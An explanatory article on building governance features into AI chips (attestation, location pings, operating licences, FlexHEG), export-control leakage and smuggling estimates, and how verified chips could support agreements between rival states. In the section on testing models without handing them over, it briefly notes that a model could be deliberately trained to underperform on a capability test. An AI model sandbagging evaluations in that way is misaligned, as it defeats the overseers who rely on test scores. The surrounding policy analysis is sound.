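# The strategic case for and against building governance into AI hardware

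## What does it mean to build governance into AI hardware?

An AI chip is a processor made for training or running large AI models in data centres. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs), such as the H100. Building governance into such a chip means giving it a function that lets an outside party, usually a government or the manufacturer, verify or restrict how or where its owner uses it. A chip with such a function might report which country it is in, prove which software it has loaded, or run much more slowly when a digital permission expires.

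Researchers call these functions hardware-enabled mechanisms; "governance features" is a plainer name. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, include functions in network cards and switches as well as in chips. They also point out that some features need no new hardware, because a manufacturer can add them by updating the chip's firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls it, and using its existing security circuits.

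The idea has begun to move from think tanks into company policy and proposed legislation. Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that cloud companies outside the US whose main business is renting out AI chips will have to run Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's software for verifying the identity and location of GPUs. A bill before the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require some way of detecting whether exported chips have been smuggled.

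### Why chips

Compute, the processing power available for training or running AI models, is one of the main inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. O'Gara and colleagues report that the amount used in the largest training runs grew more than fourfold a year over the preceding decade. Anyone who has a copy of data or an algorithm can make another, but a chip is a physical object that sits in one place, draws power, and can be withheld by its seller. Officials can also count chips, and Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the number of operations chips perform gives a rough measure of the model they can train.

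The supply chain is narrow too. Nvidia designs most of these chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), and the Dutch company ASML is a key supplier of manufacturing equipment. A requirement on a few firms would therefore cover nearly every new chip that can train a leading model. Ansari warns that this depends on manufacturing staying concentrated, and thinks the opportunity is shrinking. A rule aimed at high-end data-centre AI chips need not affect phones or cars, since these chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced as of 2023, according to a figure cited by O'Gara and colleagues.

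Export controls already let officials refuse a buyer at the moment of sale. Once a chip has gone abroad, however, exporters and officials have no reliable way to learn who holds it, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Much of the interest in governance features comes from the wish to detect diversion, the movement of an exported chip to an unauthorised user or country.

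### Reporting, verifying, restricting

Ansari sorts hardware proposals by whether they monitor, verify or enforce. For features of the chip itself, the division works out like this.

Reporting features identify a chip and its location. The standard example is location verification, in which a server times the chip's reply to a message and calculates the farthest away the chip could be. No information about the chip's work needs to leave the data centre, and the result doesn't change how the chip runs.

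Verification features produce evidence about how a chip is used. An H100 can already prove to a customer which firmware it has loaded. Researchers would like to extend this to the computations a chip runs. For example, a chip could count its operations and sign the total, which would let a developer show a regulator that a training run stayed under a legal threshold without handing over code or data.

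Restricting features limit what the chip can do. In January 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, described a licensing scheme under which a GPU drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires.

The features depend on one another. A location report is of little use unless the chip can prove its identity, and a regulator might renew a licence only for a chip that has passed a location check. Nearly all the features rely on the same technique, remote attestation.

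### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation is a signed message from a chip that proves to a distant party which chip it is and what software it runs. It uses a pair of mathematically linked numbers. The private key stays secret inside the chip and produces signatures; anyone who has the public key can check those signatures but cannot forge them. Ansari describes the version on Nvidia's H100, and O'Gara and colleagues describe the general scheme. Put together, the steps are these:

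1. At the factory, the manufacturer fuses a private key into the chip and records the matching public key.
2. When the chip powers up, a procedure called secure boot checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware and blocks anything unsigned.
3. The verifier, the distant party who wants the proof, sends the chip a fresh random number.
4. The chip measures its own state, typically by computing a short digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded, and signs the result together with the random number.
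5. The verifier checks the signature against the public key and compares the fingerprint with those of approved software.

The random number stops an owner from recording one good answer and replaying it for months.

The verifier then knows that a particular chip is running particular software at that moment, but not which model the chip is training or on what data. Ansari cites a 2024 assessment by Lennart Heim and colleagues that a workload cannot yet be checked in detail without looking at the customer's code or data. Confidential computing, hardware protection that keeps data and programs secret from the owner of the machine they run on, may eventually remove this limit. In April 2026, however, Ansari found that the versions for GPUs did not yet cover jobs spread across many chips, and leading training runs use thousands.

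Attestation also depends on the private key staying secret. If an owner can extract the key from a chip and load it onto another device, that device can impersonate the chip from anywhere. Owners normally have no reason to do this, because attestation exists to protect them or their paying customers. O'Gara and colleagues stress that when attestation is used for governance, the attacker may be the person with physical access to the chip. CNAS acknowledges that commercial security features do not typically withstand a well-resourced attacker with such access. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying a GPU by its hardware characteristics, which leaves no stored key to steal. In small-scale tests, the method identified previously seen GPUs with up to 100% accuracy.

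### How a ping limits where a chip can be

Ping-based location verification adds a time measurement to attestation. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains it in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* using the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. A trusted server at a known place, called a "landmark", sends the chip a challenge, the chip returns a signed reply, and the server records how long the exchange took.

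Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, or roughly 200 km per millisecond. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* turns this into a simple bound:

D = 200 × T

Here T is the one-way travel time in milliseconds and D is the greatest possible distance in kilometres. The landmark measures the round trip, so the verifier halves that time to get T. A reply after 10 milliseconds means at most 5 milliseconds each way, which puts the chip within 1,000 km. If the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur, that rules out China. A reply after 30 milliseconds allows a radius of 3,000 km, which includes Guangzhou, so the check can't show whether the chip is in China or is much closer and has a slow connection.

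So the method gives only a maximum distance. Internet traffic often takes indirect routes. In IAPS's example, a message from Moscow to New York covers 11,050 km, against about 7,500 km in a straight line. Detours and congestion add time, so the true distance is usually well below that maximum. An owner can deliberately add more delay, but this only widens the circle of possible locations, and a regulator can treat a chip as suspect if nobody can confirm that it is somewhere permitted.

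Making a distant chip look close is harder, because its reply would have to travel faster than light does in a cable. A radio or satellite link might make this possible, since its signals approach 300 km per millisecond. A cautious verifier can assume that speed, so that a 10-millisecond round trip allows a distance of up to 1,500 km, but it will then fail to clear many chips that are where they should be. Some schemes instead estimate distance from typical internet delays. This gives a smaller estimated area, but an owner who leases a private fibre line can send replies faster than is typical and make the chip seem closer than it is.

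With several landmarks, the chip must lie where all the circles overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a prototype for rented GPUs that draws a circle around each landmark and rejects any claimed location outside the overlap.

GPS would be far more precise, but it is poorly suited to verifying where chips are. IAPS cites researchers who spent about $200 building a device that fakes GPS signals, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* adds that satellite signals often cannot get through the walls of a data centre.

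*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that a chip can reply to a ping only once someone has installed it and connected it to a network, so pings cannot detect a diversion while the chip is in a crate or a warehouse. A chip's location also doesn't reveal who is renting it over the internet.

### How an operating licence works

An operating licence is a time-limited digital permission that a chip needs to keep running at full speed. Without it, the chip stops or slows down. RAND's variant, "offline licensing", limits how much work the chip can do instead of how many days it can run. Kulp and colleagues divide this variant into a licence, a meter and a throttle.

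The licence is a short file that a regulator or manufacturer signs with its private key. The chip holds the matching public key in memory that the owner cannot rewrite, so it can tell a genuine licence from a forged one. Each licence names a single chip, so a copy will not work on another. It also carries a serial number, and the chip rejects old numbers so that the owner cannot use the same licence twice. The meter tracks a proxy for computation, such as clock cycles, energy or data moved to memory. Once the chip has used up its allowance, the throttle activates.

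Under this design, the permission expires on its own, so nobody has to send a shutdown command. CNAS stresses this, and its working paper does not advocate a power to switch chips off at will. But the issuer can still decline to grant the next licence, so for the owner the difference is mainly that they have notice.

Intel already sells something similar under the name Intel On Demand, in which customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of a processor. This is decent evidence that licensing can work as a product, but weaker evidence that it would hold against a government. A state that broke the lock on smuggled AI chips would gain a supercomputer, so it has more reason to try than a customer who wants to avoid Intel's fee.

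Restrictions can also be narrower than an off-switch. Kulp and colleagues proposed a "fixed set", in which a chip exchanges data at high speed only with a pre-approved group of other chips. The buyer could run models on the group but would struggle to assemble the huge clusters that frontier training needs.

### Where the idea came from

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) listed hardware among the ways to make claims about AI checkable, and discussed secure hardware for machine learning and precise measurement of compute. The link to export policy came in October 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, asked for technical solutions that could limit the training of dangerous models. BIS indicated that chips with such features might be exempt from the controls.

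Two reports followed in January 2024. In CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers argued that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already contained many of the necessary parts. They proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from operating unless its firmware was valid and up to date and, where the rules required a licence, the licence was current. They expected the security work to take leading firms 18 months to four years. The RAND report by Kulp and colleagues, published ten days later, addressed the BIS question directly and proposed offline licensing and the fixed set.

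Later that year, *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more ambitious approach, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), to support international governance of AI. A month earlier, the *flex HEGs memo* (2024) had set two conditions: nobody should be able to bypass the check without permanently disabling the device, and decision-makers should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

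*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the design. A "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can inspect the data and instructions going in and out. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both. If someone tries to open it, the system wipes the secret keys, and in a stricter version it also permanently disables the chip by burning out microscopic fuses. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) keeps the processor and the enclosure separate, partly so that different parties could design and build them, which could matter to governments that do not trust each other's engineers.

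### What exists in late 2026

| Feature | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot and attestation | Proves which chip and firmware are running | Shipped on Nvidia's H100 |
| Fleet Intelligence | Lets owners show the identity and location of their GPUs | In use on more than 100,000 GPUs |
| Ping check with landmark servers | Limits how far away a chip can be | Prototyped on H100s |
| Hardware fingerprinting | Identifies a GPU without a stored key | Small-scale tests |
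| Operating licence | Stops or slows an unlicensed chip | Sold for some Intel processor functions; a proposal for AI chips |
| Tamper-resistant compute meter | Proves how much computation a chip has done | Proposed; the H100's existing counters were built for debugging |
| FlexHEG | Checks or enforces rules that can change | Proposed |

The reporting features are advancing fastest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated ping-based tracking as highly feasible but two to four years away. By September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald said officials and companies could put it in place within about a year, and Nvidia had confirmed that it was developing a version that times signals to its own servers. Restricting features have made no comparable progress. Ansari says hardware off-switches still need research and development, and considers remote disablement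 politically speculative even if engineers can build it.

### Who is for it, who is against it

Supporters want different things from the chips. National-security analysts at CNAS and IAPS mainly want effective export controls. AI-safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute, which welcomed the BIS request, also hope for a way to check that developers and governments keep to limits on dangerous AI. Among opponents, Nvidia has argued that kill switches would be a gift to hackers, and chipmakers have reasons to worry about cost and lost sales. Privacy and security critics recall the Clipper chip, a US government encryption device of the 1990s with a built-in way for officials to read private messages. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, replies that a location check does not decrypt anything, and that under the bill the data stays with companies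 unless they find credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Foreign governments may also object to any chip that another state can disable.

Much of this argument goes wrong because "governance" covers features that differ so much in strength. CNAS puts the Clipper chip in the same category as the Secure Enclave, the module that helps protect Apple's phones from thieves and unauthorised apps. The risk that hackers could seize an off-switch is a serious objection to operating licences, but a weak one to a server that only times a chip's reply to estimate its location. A private fibre line could falsify that estimate, but this wouldn't affect a licence scheme unless the licence depended on the estimate. Supporters can also wrongly treat one feature's success as evidence that another will work. The H100's attestation works well for cloud customers, who are not trying to break it, but a FlexHEG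 enclosure would have to withstand a government laboratory that was.

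## What could chip-level rules do that export bans cannot?

In export policy, the main argument for governance features is that they would let a government aim its controls better. It goes roughly like this:

1. Officials apply export controls at the point of sale, based on the chip's performance, its destination and the buyer.
2. Those facts don't settle where the chip ends up or what it does there, so officials have to refuse many harmless sales to stop a few dangerous ones.
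3. A feature inside the chip keeps working after the sale, so it could reveal a broken condition or limit the harm.
4. A government could therefore approve sales that it now refuses, on narrower conditions.

Good evidence shows how export controls work and how they leak. How much chip-level rules could help depends heavily on the feature, and any prediction that a government would then relax its export controls is a guess about politics.

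### How export controls sort buyers

The US rules of October 2023, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), combine a performance threshold with groups of countries. Officials presume approval for sales to most of the countries covered, but presume denial for sales to China. Chinese-owned companies in other countries lose the presumption of approval. A hospital in Shanghai that wants a top chip therefore faces the same presumption of denial as a weapons laboratory there.

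A later rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) lets officials consider some chip sales to China case by case, but whether a chip is eligible, as Nvidia's H200 is, still depends on its processing performance and memory bandwidth.

Export rules also restrict some end uses, including supercomputers in China, but these uses are hard to detect. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains in Tavenner's interview *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relies on trade data, intelligence, tips, companies' own disclosures and occasional checks abroad to catch diversion.

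CNAS argued in January 2024 that export controls this blunt must be broad to be effective, and that this breadth hurts American firms and alienates partner countries. BIS had already heard a similar complaint from a member of Congress, who passed on a constituent's warning that overly broad rules would leave a gap for foreign products, including Chinese ones, to fill. BIS replied that it wanted the controls to be as focused as possible.

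### How many chips get through

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. This matches the central estimate of 466,000 in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Its 90% range runs from 211,000 to almost 1.1 million. Because many of the chips were more powerful than an H100, 466,000 of them would have as much computing power as about 660,000 H100s, roughly a third of all the AI compute in China.

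Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers at Epoch AI estimated the total from both the export side and the Chinese side. For the export side, they took alleged cases from indictments and journalism, discounted them for false or exaggerated claims, and scaled up for undetected smuggling. For the Chinese side, they multiplied the likely number of grey-market sellers by the number of chips each might handle in a year, which they put at 204 to 12,000 in normal times. The export-side estimate was equivalent to about 530,000 H100s, and the Chinese-side estimate to about 700,000.

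Estimates of how many chips are smuggled depend heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI's central estimate of that share is about a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Each detected chip would represent 1.25 smuggled chips if the share were 80%, and ten if it were 10%. Epoch AI says the available evidence is not enough to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

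Other estimates are similar, but they are not independent of each other. CNAS (2025) put the 2024 total at around 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI modelled its Chinese-side estimate on the CNAS work, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure to make a third estimate.

The known cases give a lower number, about 157,000 chips in Epoch AI's table. Feldgoise treats the known schemes as a minimum for the total. Epoch AI is more careful and calls its tally of cases neither a floor nor a ceiling, because courts have not yet tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. Two entries account for about 130,000 of the chips:

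- About 80,000 come from a US prosecution over $2.5 billion of servers made by Supermicro, an American company. According to Epoch AI, the original indictment explicitly claims only that $510 million worth reached China.
- About 50,000 come from Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, and Nvidia could account for about 86,000 at its sites.

Epoch AI counted these separately because the companies involved appeared to be different, but newer charges cast some doubt on that. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) describes an expanded indictment that prosecutors announced in December 2026. It accuses a Chinese executive of conspiring to divert servers for Megaspeed, according to Scripps News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips*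 (2026). If the two entries overlapped completely, the table's total would drop to about 107,000 chips. Epoch AI mentions a plea deal, the firmest evidence, in only one case, which involved 1,776 chips.

The total amount diverted is open to debate, but there is very little room to argue that diversion is trivial. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes companies that appeared legitimate, transit through Southeast Asia and relabelled goods. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, also reports purchases by universities. Many of these schemes begin with a sale that looks acceptable on paper, so stricter paperwork checks would miss many of them.

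### RAND's proposal to exempt chips

BIS illustrated the exemption it offered in its October 2023 rule with a group of up to 256 AI chips that could communicate quickly with each other but at no more than one gigabyte per second with anything outside the group. Each device would use a key held in tamper-proof hardware to produce a cryptographic signature proving that it belonged to the group. BIS asked for designs that would be hard to circumvent, along with their cost, timing and likely demand.

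Kulp and colleagues at RAND took up this offer, and their report's subtitle repeats BIS's wording about exempting chips. Their "fixed set" proposal closely follows the BIS example, while their offline licence caps each chip's computation. Under either proposal, a company could export a chip that is as fast as a banned one because the hardware would limit what the buyer could do with it.

Neither design would distinguish a hospital from a weapons laboratory. With 256 chips, a hospital could train a small model on medical scans, and a laboratory could train a small model for weapons design. The fixed set separates buyers who need thousands of closely linked chips from buyers who don't. That is useful if the main danger is training frontier models, but much less useful if the danger is an existing model that runs on a few dozen chips.

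CNAS proposed a broader scheme in which officials would grant export licences more freely for some places when a chip had stronger security, and could change the conditions later through a software update. For the near term, it suggested firmware that ties a chip's operating licence to the terms of its export licence, as an extra precaution on exports already planned for places with a high risk of diversion. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a reliable location report would also let honest owners prove that their chips had not gone to a restricted buyer, which could reduce the burden of compliance.

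### One order for 50,000 chips

Suppose a cloud company in a third country orders 50,000 H100s. It says it will rent them to hospitals, banks and universities but, unknown to officials, it plans to keep 40,000 and sell 10,000 to a broker who will move them to China.

| Decision | What it prevents | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the sale | Any misuse of these chips | No honest use of them either |
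| Sell without conditions | Nothing, once the chips arrive | All honest use, along with diversion that may go unnoticed |
| Sell with location verification | Unnoticed diversion of installed chips, if the check works | Honest use, continued use of diverted chips, and remote use from China |
| Sell with operating licences | Long use of diverted chips, if the lock holds and the issuer knows what to refuse | Honest use, and any forbidden use that the issuer doesn't discover |

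With location verification, the 10,000 diverted chips would stop replying, or would reply too slowly to show that they were still in the permitted country, which would give officials a lead. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) finds the method valuable for such leads and for the costs it would impose on smugglers, but also finds significant shortcomings. By the time anyone investigates, the chips may be running in China, and a location check does not slow them down. The seller can refuse the buyer's next order, but that is no penalty for a shell company created for a single deal.

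Staggered delivery would help here. If the seller shipped the order in ten batches of 5,000 and held back each batch until the previous one had passed its check, a buyer who diverted the first batch would never receive the second.

Operating licences could stop the diverted chips themselves from working. Suppose each licence lasts 90 days and a chip stays useful for five years. If the issuer learned of the diversion, for example through a failed location check, and refused to renew, the broker's customers would get at most 90 days of use, or about 5% of the chip's useful life. This assumes that they can't break the lock. Shorter licences would reduce that time further, but the 40,000 honestly placed chips would then need more frequent renewals, and a late renewal could stop them from working.

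With 256 chips per group, the fixed set would split the order into about 195 groups. Hospitals and the broker's customers in China could still use them to run models, but neither could easily join the groups together for a frontier training run.

The US bill closest to passing concerns only location. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill forbids kill switches, but the passage it quotes says only that the bill may not be read as requiring features that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This wording does not ban such features, but anyone who wants operating licences would still have to get them some other way.

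### Where the argument weakens

In the example, the 40,000 chips that never moved could also be doing forbidden work. A customer in China could rent them over the internet, and they would still pass every location check. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might run cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The article's claim that tracking chips in real time is not feasible at scale looks too pessimistic given the spread of Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, but a chip's location still doesn't show who is using it remotely. Epoch AI's smuggling total excludes remote use because US rules generally allowed it in April 2026, though they have since begun to restrict it. If location checks made smuggling harder, renting would presumably become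 more attractive.

Rules that depend on what the chips are used for are much further off. To tell the hospital from the weapons laboratory, a regulator would need to know who was using the chips, which program they were running and what data they were feeding it, across every chip in the job. A count of operations measures only the size of the job. CNAS suggests that users could prove specific claims, for example about the dataset behind a training run. But proof that a laboratory trained one model on medical scans would not show what it did with the same chips the following week. The regulator would have to account for all the time on all the chips, and Ansari finds that the hardware mechanisms in policy proposals remain largely unexamined as engineering. For now, officials have to learn a buyer's purpose from customer checks and intelligence, and the hardware can at best help enforce rules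 based on what they already know.

Chris Rohlf, a security engineer, argues that unless every GPU powerful enough to fall under the controls carries the feature, there is "no protection at all", because an adversary will use chips without it (Rohlf 2024). That seems too strong. Under RAND's scheme, chips without the feature would stay under export control, so exempting chips that have it would not make the others easier to buy. But smugglers already get controlled chips in large numbers, and they would prefer chips without the feature because nobody can restrict them. The feature would do little about these older chips until they wore out or became obsolete.

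Even if the features worked, a government might add them and keep every ban. CNAS saw this risk for chipmakers and proposed that the Commerce Department commit in advance to giving firms that built specified security features better access to export markets. Other supporters offer less. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* would lower the number of chips that buyers in less trusted countries can import under a licence exception, then let them buy up to the old limit of 1,700 if the extra chips have a "High Security" certificate. A buyer who accepted the features would get back roughly what it had before, and rebuilding.tech states that the proposal "does not roll back current export controls".

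Governance features could replace broad bans only if a government were willing to relax its bans in exchange for them, and there is little sign of one so far. When BIS eased its policy on sales to China in January 2026, it chose the chips by performance. On 1 December 2026, the day after Nvidia announced its location requirement for foreign cloud companies, EconoTimes reported that the Commerce Department would require licences for advanced-chip shipments to five more countries, with an exception for companies headquartered in the US. Governments may have good reasons to hold back, since relaxing a ban in return for a weak safeguard could leave them worse off.

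## Could governed chips make agreements between rivals possible?

A government can change its own export rules whenever it likes. Slowing AI development alone is harder, because a state that holds back while its rival carries on may lose ground. Both might be better off if both held back, but neither has a good way to check on the other. This is a commitment problem, in which two parties who would prefer mutual restraint race anyway because neither can rely on the other's promise.

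AI companies have the same difficulty. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes American developers as increasingly agreeing that progress may soon need to slow, but that no lab can slow down alone without losing ground to its rivals. O'Gara and colleagues explain that suspicion is enough to keep a race going, because a company that thinks its competitors may be breaking a rule fears falling behind if it complies. Everyone then speeds up and faces more risk.

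### When is it rational to hold back?

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing, with these illustrative payoffs:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| A races | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Both states prefer mutual restraint to every other outcome, including racing against a restrained rival. But A has to choose without knowing what B will do. If A thinks B will comply with probability p, A's expected payoff is 3p from restraint and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing. Restraint is therefore better only if p is above 50%. At 40%, A expects 1.2 from restraint and 1.4 from racing, so it races. B knows this, which gives it less reason to hold back. In this game, reassuring each state that the other will comply would be enough to secure restraint.

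Real rivals may also be tempted to cheat. Suppose mutual restraint is still worth 3 to each state, but a state that secretly cheats on a compliant rival gets 4 if nobody notices and 1 if the rival finds out and starts racing too. If the chance of detection is d, cheating is worth 4(1 − d) + d, or 4 − 3d, on average. This is less than the 3 from complying when d is above one third. Monitoring can therefore deter cheating even if it would miss a lot of it. The detection chance needed rises with the temptation, though. If undetected cheating were worth 7, d would have to exceed two thirds.

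Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, built a more detailed model for agreements that rely on FlexHEG. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1, and the value of both catastrophe and losing the race at 0. A state then has no reason to cheat as long as

W × (1 − c) × q < 1

where W is the value of winning the race, c is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and q is the chance that the first state to cheat goes on to win. With W at 1.5 and c at 10%, the agreement is stable if q is below 74%. Aarne and Petrie think fast detection could plausibly keep q below that, because a rival that notices early has time to respond.

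The result depends much more on W than on the risk of catastrophe. Removing that risk entirely would lower the limit on q only to 67%, while raising W to 2, so that winning is worth twice as much as cooperating, would lower it to 56%. Above a W of about 2.2, a cheater with an even chance of winning would still cheat, and better monitoring can't push the odds much below even. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise but say W could be anywhere from 2 to 10 for states that value extra territory and resources in proportion to their size. They also acknowledge that most states would rather lose to a human rival than be destroyed, which makes racing somewhat more attractive than the model implies.

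A state that is already ahead is harder to persuade to join an agreement. Aarne and Petrie say that a leader with an 80% chance of winning might still join, but under their formula, with W at 1.5, the risk of catastrophe would have to be above about 17%. If the risk were lower, the lagging state would have to offer concessions.

Governed chips might raise p and d by giving each side evidence that the other is complying and a better chance of noticing when it isn't, but they can't make a state want an agreement.

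### Proving the size of a training run

Two states might agree not to train any model with more than a set number of operations. Today each would have to take the other's word that it had complied. Ansari finds that even domestic rules, including the EU's AI Act, rely on developers' self-reported figures. The Act puts extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ operations to train.

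With FlexHEG, a guarantee processor enclosed with each AI chip would count the chip's operations. The processors would exchange authenticated reports across the whole job and combine them into a single claim, for example that a model took fewer than X operations, without revealing the exact total. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* adds that FlexHEG could also prove that a given set of chips had never been used for a run above the limit.

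For this to work, the guarantee processor must monitor enough of the chip's work to count it, and it needs an accurate clock. The chips must authenticate each other, so that a developer can't leave some of them out or pass off one large run as several small ones. The owner must not be able to change the count or steal the signing key without leaving traces. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an enclosure that reveals tampering is enough for claims about past work, since the rival only needs to detect interference with a large number of devices.

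The United Nations brief lists the amount of compute and its allocation to training among the things that states could verify now or soon. That may be true of rough estimates, but Ansari finds that counting compute on the chip itself still needs research and development. More generally, Ansari finds that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature.

A limit on operations would also become less effective over time, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute. A state with more chips could use those chips to run AI research assistants that find such improvements faster. The two sides would have to keep revising the limit.

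### Testing a model without handing it over

An agreement could instead limit capabilities, for example by forbidding models that can copy themselves to other machines and keep running there without human help. To check this, a rival would normally want to examine the model, but no state would hand its best model to a competitor. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that hardware could let outsiders run sophisticated evaluations without access to the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. The developer would run an agreed test on its own protected chips, and the chips would sign the score.

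The hardware would have to keep the weights secret from the evaluator and stop the developer from altering the test. It would also have to tie the score to one set of weights, or the developer could submit a harmless model and deploy another. The strongest way to check for such a switch is to deploy the model on chips that can prove which weights they have loaded. For a public model, users could get weaker evidence by comparing its behaviour with that of a verified copy.

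This approach has a practical advantage if FlexHEG chips are scarce. Aarne and Petrie say states could then train models on ordinary chips and use FlexHEG chips only to test the finished models.

The main weakness of a signed test score is that a developer could deliberately train a model to do badly on the test, which has little to do with chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls defending against this a very difficult open problem. The chips might be able to prove that no such training took place, but doing so without exposing secrets is also very hard. Until someone solves this problem, a signed score should reassure a rival less than a signed count of operations.

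### Changing the rules by joint consent

Both of these uses leave the owner free to break the agreement and accept the consequences. FlexHEG could also enforce the agreement directly. A chip might block its own use in training above a certain size unless the model had passed its safety checks, and it would accept new rules only if every required state had signed them with its own private key. A state that wanted to leave would have to accumulate chips without these controls, which would give the others time to react.

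This requires much more of the hardware. The chip must reject unsigned updates and stop its owner from going back to an older version with looser rules. Each set of rules would expire after a fixed time so that owners have to install the next one, so the chip also needs a clock that the owner can't tamper with. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that a promise about future use is credible only if the enclosure permanently disables the chip before anyone can remove the lock, so an enclosure that merely reveals tampering is no longer enough.

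If the states can't agree on new rules before the old ones expire, all the chips lock. A state that had secretly disabled the lock on its own chips could refuse to sign the new rules and so shut down everyone else's chips. Aarne and Petrie consider letting a single state extend the old rules, but a state could sign an extension in secret and keep some of its data centres on the old rules after everyone else had moved to stricter ones. Remote attestation would help expose this, unless the state claimed that those chips had been lost in transit. Expired chips could instead fall back on basic rules that allow small computations, though Aarne and Petrie expect this to be very hard to build at first. There is also a political dispute over who should hold the signing keys.

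Enforcement also makes a failure of the lock more dangerous. When chips only report, a cheater gets a short head start before its rival does the same. When chips enforce, a state that finds a software flaw might free a very large number of its chips at once while its rival's stay locked. In the model, this raises q, the cheater's chance of winning, and Aarne and Petrie think the risk may make states less willing to sign. But an agreement that relies on reporting could collapse very suddenly, because everyone would still own unrestricted chips.

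### Would either side trust the other's chips?

A Chinese official could reasonably worry about what else an American guarantee processor might do. This worry has some precedent. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards.

Publishing the design would help, but public reviewers can miss a subtle flaw. Rivals could instead design the system together and make each other justify every choice. If they can't cooperate that closely, each side could supply its own processor, built to the same specification. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed, so a backdoor in one would be little use. In Aarne and Petrie's illustration, this might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10%, which they think could still be acceptable.

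The two processors would still need an enclosure that both sides trust, to protect the circuit that compares their outputs. That trust is harder to establish, because engineers can't formally verify physical defences as well as they can software. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one side's enclosure inside the other's, or having each side build the enclosures for its rival's chips, which would give it good reason to make them strong. They would not have each side build its rival's processors, because a hidden flaw there could let one side restrict the other's chips.

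Someone could also sabotage a sound design in the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose thorough tests on a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If an attacker slipped in 1,000 compromised chips, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. The chance passes the one-third threshold of the cheating game at about 400 chips, assuming that the tests catch every flaw. Sampling could therefore help enforce limits on training, which a cheater could break only with a large number of chips, but it would not help against someone who wants to copy a powerful model out of the protected system, which might take just one compromised device.

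An agreement would also have to cover chips that China makes for itself. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* therefore sees particular value in components that engineers can add to existing chips, though these would be easier to detach than built-in ones.

### What about secret compute?

A chip can only provide evidence about itself, so a state could run its declared data centres by the rules and train a forbidden model somewhere else.

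*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, the August 2024 memo that set out the idea, predicted that the technology would remove the need for chip registries, location checks and even human inspections. Eight months later, Aarne and Petrie were much more cautious. They proposed registering chips, data centres, chip factories and some manufacturing equipment, with random on-site inspections of each. Under their proposal, governed chips would work alongside inspections, at least in the early years.

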